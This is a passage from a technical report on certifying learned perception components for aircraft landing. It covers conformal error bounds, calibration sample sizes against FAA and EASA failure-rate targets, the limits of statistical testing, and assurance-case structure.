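Even if a flight matches the calibration data in every relevant way, the number of calibration cases limits how small the miss level can be. Aviation's targets for dangerous failures are far below any miss level in the case studies.

### Targets per flight hour and per landing

A catastrophic failure condition would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft. Under *AC 25.1309-1B*, US Federal Aviation Administration guidance on large aircraft, the average probability of such a failure should be on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour. This average is the probability of the failure during a typical flight, divided by the flight's length in hours. If flights last two hours on average, the limit for a failure that can happen only during landing is therefore about 2 × 10⁻⁹ per landing.

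The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the limit of one failure per billion flight hours comes from an objective of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours from all aircraft systems together, shared among an assumed 100 failure conditions. This limit is less extreme than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

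*CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), sets targets specifically for automatic landing. For example, when wind, weight and other conditions vary as expected, the probability that the outer landing gear touches down more than 21 metres from the centreline of a 45-metre-wide runway should be no more than 10⁻⁶. The limit is 10⁻⁵ if one condition is at its worst value. These are in effect probabilities per landing, since each landing has one touchdown.

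| Source of the figure | Allowed frequency | Counted per |
|---|---|---|
| Runway box | 3 in 10 | correctly detected runway |
| F-16 altitude monitor | 1 in 20 | flight |
| Hovering quadcopter | 1 in 10,000 | 5-second flight |
| EASA, touchdown too far to the side | 1 in a million | landing |
| FAA, catastrophic failure | 1 in a billion | flight hour |

A miss only means that an error was larger than its bound, and most misses may be harmless. If one miss in 1,000 led to a crash, a target crash probability of 10⁻⁹ would allow a miss level of 10⁻⁶. But someone would have to show that no more than one miss in 1,000 leads to a crash.

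### A billion calibration cases

By the minimum-sample formula from the first section, a finite bound at a miss level of 10⁻⁹ needs 999,999,999 exchangeable calibration cases. If each approach counts as one case, 1,000 aircraft each making five landings a day would take almost 550 years to collect them. A claim about new airports can't reach this level, because each airport counts as one case and there are fewer than a billion airports.

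The same fleet could collect the 999,999 landings needed for a miss level of 10⁻⁶ in 200 days if it recorded the true position on every landing. The bound would then equal the largest error among those landings, so if the network misidentified a taxiway as the runway even once, the bound could be too large to be useful.

Makers of conventional automatic landing systems simulate landings with accepted models of wind, turbulence and the radio signal, then use flight tests to validate the simulation, instead of relying on a count of real landings. EASA notes that these flight test programmes typically have 100 landings. 100 landings without a failure would alone show only that the failure rate is below about 3%, with 95% confidence. A camera-based system would also need a trusted model of what the camera sees, including rare combinations of glare, rain and worn markings.

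### One calibration set can be unlucky

These counts concern coverage averaged over calibration sets, but an operator has only one set.

For independent cases with continuous scores, we can calculate how much coverage varies. Replace each calibration score by its percentile among all the errors the system would make in the long run. These percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the shape of the errors. The coverage of the bound is the bound's own percentile, which is the kth smallest of n random numbers between 0 and 1. It therefore follows a beta distribution:

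coverage ~ Beta(k, n+1−k), with mean k/(n+1) and variance k(n+1−k) / [(n+1)²(n+2)].

With n = 1,000 and α = 0.01, the rank k is 991, so coverage follows a Beta(991, 10) distribution, with mean 0.990 and standard deviation 0.003. About 46% of calibration sets give coverage below 99%, and one in 20 gives a long-run miss rate above 1.56%. Coverage varies much more between small calibration sets. In the 19-approach example, it follows a Beta(19, 1) distribution, and about one set in seven gives coverage below 90%.

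*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the usual guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution. A coverage test adds more variation because the test set is also finite. With 1,000 calibration flights and 1,000 test flights, the observed coverage has a standard deviation of about 0.44 percentage points, compared with 0.31 from calibration alone.

To protect against an unlucky set, the user can choose a second probability β and ask for

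P(coverage ≥ 1−α) ≥ 1−β,

where the outer probability is over calibration sets. This is the kind of guarantee that Tebjou and colleagues give for their reachable sets. The remedy is to use a larger calibration score as the bound. If the bound is the rth largest score, its miss rate exceeds α only when fewer than r calibration errors are among the worst 1% of all possible errors (for α = 0.01). The number of such errors follows a binomial distribution, so the probability is easy to compute. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) uses this relation to pick the least cautious score that gives the required confidence.

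| Guarantee with 1,000 cases and α = 1% | Score used as the bound | Approximate bound for normal errors |
|---|---|---|
| 99% coverage on average | 10th largest | 2.6 standard deviations |
| 99% coverage with 95% confidence | 5th largest | 2.8 standard deviations |
| 99% coverage with 99% confidence | 3rd largest | 3.0 standard deviations |

The extra confidence requires few additional cases if the calculation is exact. For α = 1% and 95% confidence, the exact calculation needs 299 cases to give a finite bound. Lindemann and colleagues also give a simple formula that raises the quantile by √(ln(1/β)/(2n)), which needs about 15,000 cases, and a second formula, recommended for small miss levels, which needs about 1,700. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) uses the simple formula because its controller relies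 on one fixed calibration set throughout operation.

At a miss level of 10⁻⁹, 95% confidence requires about three billion calibration cases by the exact calculation and about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ by the simple formula.

### When the question is pass or fail

Sometimes the requirement is fixed, and the only question is how often a finished system violates it. Statisticians have used binomial confidence intervals to answer this since at least 1934, when Clopper and Pearson published theirs. The tester runs the system many times, counts the failures and calculates an upper limit on the failure probability. After 1,000 independent runs without a failure, the limit is 0.30% at 95% confidence.

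Several control studies have used conformal prediction for this purpose. In *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, Coppola and Mazo (2025) argue that such uses rest on a misreading of the theorem. One study they dispute is *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023), which bounds a robot's failure probability from simulated runs.

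Their counterexample has two calibration runs, each scored 1 if unsafe and 0 if safe. At the chosen setting, the method predicts "safe" for the next run if at least one of the two was safe, and "safe or unsafe" if both were unsafe. The theorem guarantees coverage of at least 1−E with confidence E², for any E chosen in advance. With E = 0.9, that is coverage of at least 10% with 81% confidence.

Now suppose the system fails 95% of the time. Both calibration runs are unsafe with probability 90.25%, in which case the prediction covers every outcome. In the remaining 9.75% of cases, the prediction is "safe", which is right only 5% of the time. The theorem's 81% holds only because the prediction usually rules nothing out. The theorem doesn't give 81% confidence that the failure probability is at most 90%, since the failure probability in this example is 95%.

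Coppola and Mazo are right about what the theorem guarantees, but an engineer can still use it validly by fixing the pass mark in advance and drawing a conclusion only when the prediction is "safe". The probability of wrongly concluding that the system fails at most 90% of the time is then at most 19%. This procedure is an ordinary binomial test, derived less directly.

Choosing the miss level after counting the failures requires a different proof. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) base the miss level on the number of unsafe runs when they certify a controller that switches to a learned safety policy. In *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026) repair this kind of argument with a union bound over every possible number of failures.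 With 1,000 failure-free runs, the repaired argument gives an upper limit of 0.99% on the failure probability at 95% confidence, while the binomial method gives 0.30%.

Conformal prediction therefore adds nothing when the system and the requirement are both fixed, but it is useful when the margin is still unknown. Suppose the position error exceeds a 40-metre alert limit on two of 1,000 test approaches. A binomial interval then gives 95% confidence that the error exceeds 40 metres on at most 0.63% of approaches. A designer who instead wants a limit that holds on at least 99% of approaches can use the fifth largest test error as that limit, also with 95% confidence.

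Either method needs a correction if engineers test several designs on the same runs and keep the best one. Vincent and colleagues show this with a simulated robot hand.

### Designing and certifying with the same data

Both methods set data aside, which leaves less for the design. Pick-to-Learn, the subject of Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, avoids this by using only as much data for the design as it needs:

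1. Start with an initial design and an empty training list.
2. Check the design against every data point that isn't on the list.
3. If it fails on any of them, add the point with the worst failure to the list, redesign using the whole list, and return to step 2.
4. Stop when the design works for all the remaining points.

If a short list of examples from the data set is enough to produce a design that works for all the other examples, the design probably works for new cases too. The theorem uses the length of the list to calculate an upper limit on the failure probability, which holds with a chosen confidence. This is called sample compression because the short list stands in for the full data set.

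Paccagnan and colleagues tested it on a simulated oscillator, using the same kind of polynomial reachable set as Tebjou and colleagues. With 2,000 samples and 99% confidence, the certified miss rate averaged 3.4%, while the true rate was 0.7%. At almost the same certified rate, the conformal set was about 13% larger and missed 2.3% of new states. A design with a separate test set did about as well as the conformal one.

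Pick-to-Learn gave a smaller and safer set, but its certificate overstated the true miss rate by a factor of about five, while the conformal certificate overstated it by only about 50%. Pick-to-Learn also doesn't make it practical to certify a miss rate of 10⁻⁹. Even if the initial design worked for every data point, the theorem's upper bound on the miss rate at 99% confidence would be about 6.5 divided by the number of points, so certifying 10⁻⁹ would take about 6.5 billion points.

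### From one image to one landing

A camera that takes four images a second takes 600 during a 150-second approach. If each image has a miss probability p and the misses are independent, the probability of at least one miss is 1 − (1−p)⁶⁰⁰. If either all 600 images miss or none do, the probability is p. The table also includes a case in between, where the approach has ten blocks of 60 images and either all the images in a block miss or none do.

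| Miss level per image | Independent images | Ten blocks of 60 images | Whole landing together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | nearly 100% | 40% | 5% |
| 1% | 99.8% | 9.6% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 5.8% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁹ |

When misses cluster within landings, fewer landings have a miss, but those that do are more dangerous. With a 1% miss rate per image, independent misses would occur three in a row on only about 0.06% of landings, and software that compares successive images could discard most isolated errors. If misses instead affect whole landings, the bounds are wrong from start to finish on 1% of landings, and comparing successive images may not reveal the errors.

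If the dependence between failures on different images is unknown, an engineer can use the union bound. With 600 images per landing and a failure probability of p per image, the risk per landing is at most 600p. Guaranteeing a target of 10⁻⁶ per landing this way requires a p of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁹. Scoring each landing as a whole avoids this conversion.

For the same overall failure probability, faster systems and longer flights require a lower failure probability per input. If flight-control software processes ten inputs a second, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours requires a probability of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input (Butler and Finelli, 1993, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*).

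### Why testing can't reach one in a billion

Butler and Finelli treat the software as a black box, feeding it realistic inputs and recording only whether it fails. A system that meets the ten-hour target above would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, and one failure is too few to estimate the failure rate reliably.

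Correcting faults during the test doesn't solve the problem. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first correction and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 faults before the program met the target. Finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years, because the remaining faults show up more and more rarely.

Littlewood and Strigini consider a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure. An observer with no prior opinion would give it a probability of t₀/(t₀+t) of running for another t hours without failure. Showing an even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore takes a billion failure-free hours of testing. Likewise, in the conformal example in the first section, a bound equal to the largest of 19 errors has an even chance of holding on all of the next 19 approaches.

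Strong prior evidence could justify more confidence, but it is hard to obtain. If a company's development method has produced ten highly reliable products in ten attempts, Littlewood and Strigini would give the eleventh an 11/12 probability, or about 92%, of being highly reliable too. They also consider mathematical proof, which can show that software matches its specification but not that the specification matches the real world.

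These arguments are about conventional software with design faults, but they depend only on its failure record, so they apply equally to a neural network tested as a black box.

### Sharing the target between components

The reply to this argument is that no single component has to reach a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. Aircraft designers already avoid depending on one component, because FAA guidance requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however improbable. Even a camera system with a proven failure rate of 10⁻⁹ would therefore not be acceptable as the only protection against a catastrophe.

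Suppose a landing fails only if two systems both fail, each with probability 10⁻⁵ per landing. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail is 10⁻¹⁰. A finite conformal bound at 10⁻⁵ needs 99,999 cases, which an airline could collect. But if 1% of each system's failures come from a cause that also disables the other, the probability that both fail is at least 10⁻⁷, a thousand times higher. Under the FAA guidance, failures count as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent.

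Independence is doubtful for software. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson had programmers write 27 versions of one program, then ran the versions on a million inputs. Different versions failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even if the programmers share no mistakes, because some inputs are hard for everyone.

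Fog could make two runway detectors fail together. Suppose each misses the runway on 0.1% of clear approaches and 9.1% of foggy ones, and one approach in ten is foggy. Each then misses on 1% of approaches overall. If their errors were independent across all approaches, both would miss on 0.01% of them. Even if their errors are independent within each kind of weather, both miss on 0.083%, about eight times as often.

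Tests long enough to measure each system's failure rate may be far too short to reveal shared causes of failure. Butler and Finelli imagine software versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure. A tester who took this as proof that the versions fail independently would estimate the joint failure rate at around 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, when the true rate is 10⁻⁷. Two systems that work differently, such as a camera and a satellite receiver, share fewer causes of failure than two networks trained on the same images, but they may still rely on the same wrong runway coordinate in a database.

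A runtime monitor can divide the target without assuming independence, because

P(undetected fault) = P(fault) × P(monitor misses it, given a fault).

In the navigation budget of Thys and colleagues, a vision fault occurs on 1.6 approaches in 10,000, and on the more lenient reading of their figures, the monitor may miss one fault in 1,000. Together these give an undetected-fault rate of 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ per approach. Confirming that rate directly at 95% confidence would take about 19 million approaches without an undetected fault. Confirming the two rates separately, each at 95% confidence, would take about 18,700 approaches without any fault and about 3,000 faults, all detected by the monitor. Both limits would then hold together with at least 90% confidence.

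The 18,700 approaches contain none of those 3,000 faults, so engineers would have to create them in a simulator or by altering images. The monitor's result then applies only to the faults they thought of. A condition such as low sun on a wet runway, which might mislead the detector and the monitor together, could be missing from both datasets.

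## What do aviation authorities require of a learned component?

No realistic test can demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, so aviation authorities also examine how a component was built. They have settled methods for doing this with conventional software but are still writing methods for machine learning.

### Why tracing code to requirements doesn't work

Most airborne software follows the DO-178C standard, which both EASA and the FAA accept. Engineers break each requirement for the aircraft into requirements for its systems, then for software items, and then into code. They must be able to trace the code back to the requirements. They also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests have run, which helps them find code that no requirement calls for.

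A requirement might be to warn the crew if the aircraft is below 200 feet and the runway isn't in view. In code, this is an if-statement that a reviewer can compare with the requirement, and running both of its outcomes takes at least two tests. A runway detector has millions of numerical weights, and nobody can identify the ones that implement "find the runway threshold". The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* describes the chain of requirements as broken at this point, because the lowest-level requirements are the trained algorithm itself.

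Structural coverage also stops being informative. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can give 100% coverage of a network. The network performs the same additions and multiplications on every image, including a photograph of an empty field.

EASA's replacement is learning assurance, a planned process for finding and correcting errors in the data and training, and for showing that the trained model performs well on new inputs. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V that runs down from requirements to design and back up through testing. Learning assurance adds a second V for data, training and checking the model, which makes a W.

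### The texts and their legal force

EASA published Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper is guidance, not law, and following it doesn't guarantee approval. However, EASA can apply it to a particular project through a document called a Certification Review Item. EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03, with comments due by 12 August. The proposal adds guidance on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), symbolic AI (explicit rules and logic) and advanced automation.

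Binding European requirements will come through a separate process. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation (NPA 2025-07) in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, which doesn't. Comments closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA had not yet published its responses as of September. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to individual areas of aviation.

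The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) amends both the AI Act and the main EU aviation safety regulation. The Council gave its final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

The FAA's July 2024 roadmap is a plan and imposes no requirements. It separates "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI, since they already require that a system perform its intended function and that failures be mitigated. Learning AI is a lower priority and may need new regulations. The roadmap scheduled two draft policy documents for late 2024 and position papers on specific uses for early 2026, but gave no date for advisory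 circulars, the FAA's usual form of general guidance. Meanwhile, applicants and the FAA agree on the necessary evidence for each project in documents called issue papers.

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint process standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Like DO-178C, it would become an accepted way to comply only if the authorities recognized it. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, gave a publication target of June 2026. The first SAE ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December.

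| Text | Status | Kinds of learning |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Guidance, March 2024 | Supervised, with first objectives for unsupervised |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 03 | Proposed guidance, June 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposed specifications, November 2025 | Supervised and unsupervised |
| FAA roadmap | Plan, July 2024 | Learned AI first |
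| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft voluntary standard | Supervised, with no learning in operation |

EASA's main concern about the joint standard is whether it will be ready in time for the European rules. The FAA's main concern, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, is that the standard focuses on the development process instead of the finished component. A conformal bound is evidence about the finished component, so it could help with the FAA's concern, but it can't show that the developers followed a sound process.

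### How critical the component may be

Each component gets an assurance level from A to E, depending on how much harm its failure could cause. Level A is for catastrophic failures, B for hazardous ones, C for major, D for minor, and E for those with no effect on safety.

EASA will initially accept supervised learning only at assurance level C or below, and unsupervised learning only at level D. The draft joint standard also sets C as the highest level for airborne systems, but for air traffic systems it allows one level higher than EASA does.

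A wrong position estimate close to the ground in fog could cause a crash, so a camera system for landing in low visibility would probably need level A or B and therefore be ineligible for now. A landing aid that the crew can check against the view outside might qualify at C or D. The FAA thinks harmonized methods for highly critical learned AI might be possible three to five years after 2024.

In conventional designs, engineers can sometimes assign a component a lower assurance level because another component backs it up. EASA doesn't allow this for items inside an "AI/ML constituent", its term for the trained model and the processing around it. Putting a conformal monitor in the same constituent as the runway detector would therefore not lower the detector's assurance level.

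The approval route that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe in most detail is for a much less critical system. Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing a slower conventional calculation. The company deliberately chose a level D function. It gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, the training data and process, and test results, and the company and the FAA recorded the agreed evidence in an approved issue paper. The procedure is a useful precedent, but a pilot has far more time to reject a bad cruising altitude than a bad runway position.

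### Operating conditions and data

EASA's guidance requires an operational design domain for each AI/ML constituent, derived from the conditions in which the whole system operates. For a runway detector, this domain might cover distances up to 3 nautical miles, daylight and a minimum visibility. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on how to derive the conditions for the constituent and its networks from those of the system.

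The domain gives the range of permitted conditions, but a conformal guarantee of marginal coverage also depends on how often each condition occurs. If an airline's flights encounter fog more often than the calibration flights did, the bound can fail more often than intended, even though every flight stays inside the domain.

The data must be complete, accurate and correctly labelled, and engineers must test the model on data independent of the training data. EASA's guidance and the draft standard both divide the data into training, validation and test sets. Conformal prediction needs a fourth set for calibration. This set can't also be the test set, because the calibration errors determine the width of the bound, which is part of the product being tested.

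It would make sense to apply the same quality requirements to the calibration set, because when the bound equals the largest calibration error, a single mislabelled runway corner could determine the bound for every later flight.

### Generalization and the size of the network

EASA's objective LM-04 calls for quantifiable generalization bounds, which limit how much worse a model can perform on new data than on its development data. This is the European requirement closest to what conformal prediction offers. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, applicants typically combine extensive testing with theoretical analysis, such as measures of the model's complexity.

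A textbook bound shows why complexity is a problem. If training chooses among N possible models using n independent examples, then with probability at least 1−β,

true error rate ≤ training error rate + √[(ln N + ln(1/β)) / (2n)].

A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2^(32,000,000) possible settings, so ln N is about 22 million. With the 11,546 images that Zouzou and colleagues used for training, the square root is about 31. The formula then allows an error rate of 3,100%, which is useless as a limit because no error rate can exceed 100%. Newer complexity measures give much smaller values, but a simpler option is to freeze the network and test it on 1,000 new approaches. Only one model is then under test, so N is 1 and the square root in the same formula is 0.039 at 95% confidence.

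Conformal calibration benefits in the same way, regardless of the network's size, because the calibration data had no influence on the weights. For LM-04, an applicant would probably need the version of the guarantee that holds with a stated confidence for the particular calibration set used, because the authority approves one product, not an average over many.

EASA also commissioned a two-year research project, MLEAP, to find concrete ways to meet its learning-assurance objectives. Generalization guarantees were one of the project's three main topics, alongside representative data and robustness.

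### Would an authority accept a conformal bound?

Conformal prediction doesn't appear in the FAA's roadmap, the SAE and EUROCAE presentation, or the summary of its approach that EASA (2026) gave to Asia-Pacific authorities. None of these documents accepts a statistical coverage bound as sufficient evidence or rules one out. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the requirements in NPA 2025-07 as technology-independent, so applicants should expect to justify their choice of method to the authority.

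The FAA may be the easier audience. In technical meetings with industry, it has described six characteristics of a trained model for which it expects requirements and evidence, as Bezzecchi and colleagues report:

- **Precision:** how closely the outputs match the expected outputs in the data.
- **Behaviour:** what the model does inside its operational design domain, and outside it.
- **Expected error:** a statistical measurement of the error when the model makes predictions.
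- **Level of confidence:** a quantitative statistical assessment of how good the output is.
- **Sensitivity:** how much the output changes when the input changes slightly.
- **Data completeness:** whether the data cover all valid inputs.

A conformal interval is relevant to the requirements on expected error and level of confidence, but it contributes little to the other four requirements. For example, a detector could have 95% coverage and still move its runway box by 100 pixels when the image gets slightly darker, as long as such shifts are rare in the calibration data.

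The roadmap also lists a possible industry standard, with no date, for validating algorithms as black boxes. It would apply only to learned AI for which black-box testing is adequate. Conformal calibration treats the network as a black box, so it would fit naturally within such a standard.

### Updates and monitoring in service

Developers often train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on smaller ones in the aircraft, for example by storing each weight with fewer digits. EASA's guidance requires evidence that the conversion doesn't degrade the model's behaviour. Conversion can change the network's errors, so engineers should calibrate the conformal bound on the converted version. The FAA wants each updated version to go through safety assurance again, and the bound would need recalibrating too.

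A fixed network with a fixed bound fits the FAA's definition of learned AI. Adaptive conformal inference is harder to classify because the network stays fixed while the bound changes after each observed error. An authority might treat this as ordinary feedback or as a system that learns in operation. The draft joint standard covers only non-adaptive machine learning, so an applicant would be wise to settle the classification early.

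Both authorities expect monitoring after approval. EASA wants systems to record data for continuous safety monitoring and accident investigations, and suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect declining performance and changes in the data. An operator with a conformal bound can track the share of landings on which the error exceeded the bound, provided that accurate position data are available after the flight.

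This check is slow, however. If the miss rate doubled from 1% to 2%, an operator who accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm would need about 1,200 landings for a 90% chance of detecting the increase.

To protect the aircraft during flight, the FAA plans research on runtime assurance, in which a monitor restricts a system's output or hands over to a backup. The FAA asks why the backup isn't the primary system if it can guarantee safe performance. This is fairly easy to answer for a landing aid, because the usual backup is a missed approach, which keeps the aircraft safe but doesn't land it. The FAA also asks how confident anyone can be that the backup will work.

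### The human's role

EASA classifies AI by how work is divided between the software and its user. It also has a Level 0 for automated information processing that is not linked to decisions. The landing examples here are illustrations.

| Level | Who decides and acts | Landing example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | The pilot | A display outlines the runway |
| 1B, assistance with decisions | The pilot, with the software's support | The display suggests a missed approach |
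| 2, teaming | The software can act, and the pilot oversees and can override it | The autopilot follows the camera |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | The software, with a person monitoring remotely | A drone lands under remote supervision |
| 3B, unsupervised automation | The software alone | A drone lands with nobody watching |

These levels are separate from the assurance levels A to E. A runway display at Level 1A could still need a high assurance level if crews relied on it in fog.

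At Levels 1 and 2, users need understandable and timely information about how the system reached its result. Showing the pilot a conformal interval would help, but the pilot could easily read "95%" as the chance that the interval is correct for this landing, when the guarantee is an average over landings that may have been much easier. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" isn't enough, and asks whether the human's expected role is realistic in abnormal situations. That role would be hard to justify if the pilot had to respond to the flight-test alert, which had 0.25 seconds of guaranteed warning.

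In Thys and colleagues' risk budget, the limit on wrong guidance would be seven times stricter at Level 3B because there is no pilot to catch mistakes.

### Two runway systems

The FAA-sponsored study of Daedalean's landing guidance dates from 2021, three years before the roadmap. The system succeeded in flight at runways outside its training data. This result is evidence of generalization but doesn't bound the miss rate.

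In the same period, EASA and Daedalean published a first report on design assurance for neural networks in March 2020 and ran a second project from July 2020 to May 2021. Issue 02 of the Concept Paper then used visual landing guidance from this work as one of its examples and partially applied the paper's guidelines to it. In its roadmap, the FAA lists image recognition and perception of the surroundings among the uses it wants to study for gaps in existing assurance methods.

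The other system works on the ground, using a camera and a neural network to guide an unmanned aircraft along the middle of the runway. In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann (2024) extend their statistical analysis framework, SYSAI, to help meet EASA's assurance objectives, and combine it with a runtime monitor that can reduce the risk when something goes wrong.

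The cited EASA guidance is the first edition, from 2021, which covers only Level 1. At Level 1, a human carries out every action, but this network guides the aircraft. The application therefore belongs at Level 2 or 3, depending on whether a remote pilot keeps full oversight and can override the network. Issue 02 covers Level 2, but Level 3 guidance exists only in the proposed Issue 03.

Earlier work by He on safety boundaries used active learning, which picks each new test where the result should be most informative, often near the point where the system starts to fail. This can find failures with far fewer tests than random sampling. But an engineer can't reuse those tests as a conformal calibration set, because cases chosen for their difficulty aren't exchangeable with ordinary runs. An applicant who wants both kinds of evidence has to collect a separate random sample for calibration.

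## What must an assurance case based on conformal bounds show?

An assurance case for a landing aid is a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It connects the evidence that an authority or airline will receive when deciding on the aid: coverage rates, test results, training records and failure analyses. An assurance case that deals only with safety is also called a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) explains that the developer has to explain why the evidence shows that the risk is acceptable, which a checklist of good practice does not require.

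### Claims, evidence and assumptions

A small part of such a case might look like this:

- **Claim:** The sideways position error stays within 40 metres on at least 99% of approaches.
- **Evidence:** On 1,000 recorded approaches, the fifth largest error was 38 metres.
- **Argument:** With 1,000 independent approaches, the fifth largest error is a limit that holds on at least 99% of future approaches, with 95% confidence.
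- **Assumption:** Future approaches come from the same distribution as the recorded ones.

Under UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, an argument is valid only if evidence supports every claim and that evidence rests on objective data, according to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026). In this example, the assurance case would also have to show that the airline measured the errors correctly.

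Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe a method from the University of York for building a safety case for a learned component. It has six stages:

1. **Scope.** Decide which of the system's safety requirements the component has to meet.
2. **Requirements.** Translate them into measurable requirements for the model.
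3. **Data.** Collect separate data for development, internal testing and final verification.
4. **Learning.** Train the model and record the reasons for each design decision.
5. **Verification.** Check the model by testing, formal proof or both. The developers must not see the verification data.
6. **Deployment.** Install the model and show that the whole system tolerates its mistakes.

Each stage has an argument pattern, a template that engineers fill in with their own claims and evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) is a safety case built from these patterns for a neural network that detects pedestrians in an emergency braking system. The full process produces 34 items of evidence.

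AMLAS covers only the learned component and assumes that an earlier analysis set the right safety requirements for it. The assurance case for a landing aid must also cover the aircraft, the pilot and the fallback.

### A worked argument for a landing aid

Suppose an airline wants to use a camera-based landing aid on clear daytime approaches to 12 airports. The display shows how far the aircraft is from its intended path and a conformal error bound. It warns the pilot if the bound is wider than the alert limit or if a monitor detects a fault. The pilot flies the aircraft and breaks off the approach after a warning. Guidance is misleading if the position error exceeds the alert limit and no warning appears within two seconds.

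The top claim of the assurance case is that misleading guidance is acceptably rare, and that the system and the pilot catch it in time. We can define "acceptably rare" using the budget from Thys and colleagues, which allows wrong guidance without an alert on 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ of approaches.

If the bound has a 1% miss level and every miss is dangerous, the monitors can fail to detect only one miss in about 29,000. If only one miss in 1,000 takes the error beyond the alert limit, they can fail to detect one in 29 of those. But conformal calibration doesn't establish the one-in-1,000 figure, because it doesn't limit the size of a miss. Confirming that figure directly, with 95% confidence, would take about 300,000 approaches without an error beyond the alert limit.

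The top claim rests on ten premises.

| Premise | Evidence that would support it | Observation that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The score measures the hazard | An analysis linking the score to position error in metres | A dangerous approach with a low score |
| Calibration approaches represent the stated conditions | A random sample of the airline's own approaches | A common condition that the sample lacks |
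| Calibration data are independent of training and tuning | A log of who used which data, and when | A threshold that engineers tuned on calibration approaches |
| The bound is narrow enough to act on | Bound widths at each distance, compared with the alert limit | Frequent warnings on good approaches |
| The bound covers missed and wrong detections | A calibration set that keeps every approach, including failures | A failed detection that engineers left out |
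| Bounds on separate stages combine | A union bound over the stages, or one score for the final position | Larger corner errors on the detector's real crops than in calibration |
| The aircraft stays safe while the bound holds | A proof or simulations that include the pilot's responses | An unsafe path on which every error is within its bound |
| The system detects violations and has a fallback | Detection rates for deliberately created faults | One fault that disables both the camera and its monitor |
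| The pilot has time to respond | Simulator trials with unexpected warnings | Pilots who respond too late or ignore the warning |
| Recalibration follows every change | A record linking each bound to one version of the system | A flight with new software and an old bound |

### The score and the data

Zouzou and colleagues bound runway detection errors in pixels and Vilfroy and colleagues bound them in angles, but the hazard depends on the error in the aircraft's estimated position, in metres. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, warn that corner errors of more than two pixels can put the estimated position off by hundreds of metres, mostly along the flight path. Because the effect of a pixel error depends on distance, a harmless error and a dangerous one can have the same score in pixels.

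One AMLAS example makes a requirement more specific by stating that a box around a pedestrian must be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. The runway margins from the earlier example would fail a rule like this because, even at a 30% miss level, they make a perfect 180-by-120-pixel box about 11.5% wider and 11.9% taller.

Published work supplies only part of the evidence that the data represent the stated conditions. Dario and colleagues set their own limits on the aircraft's position and orientation and removed the LARD training images outside them, which left 7,868 of 12,212. They couldn't check the weather or lighting of each image because the data set doesn't record them. Such limits also can't ensure that the data contain the right mix of conditions.

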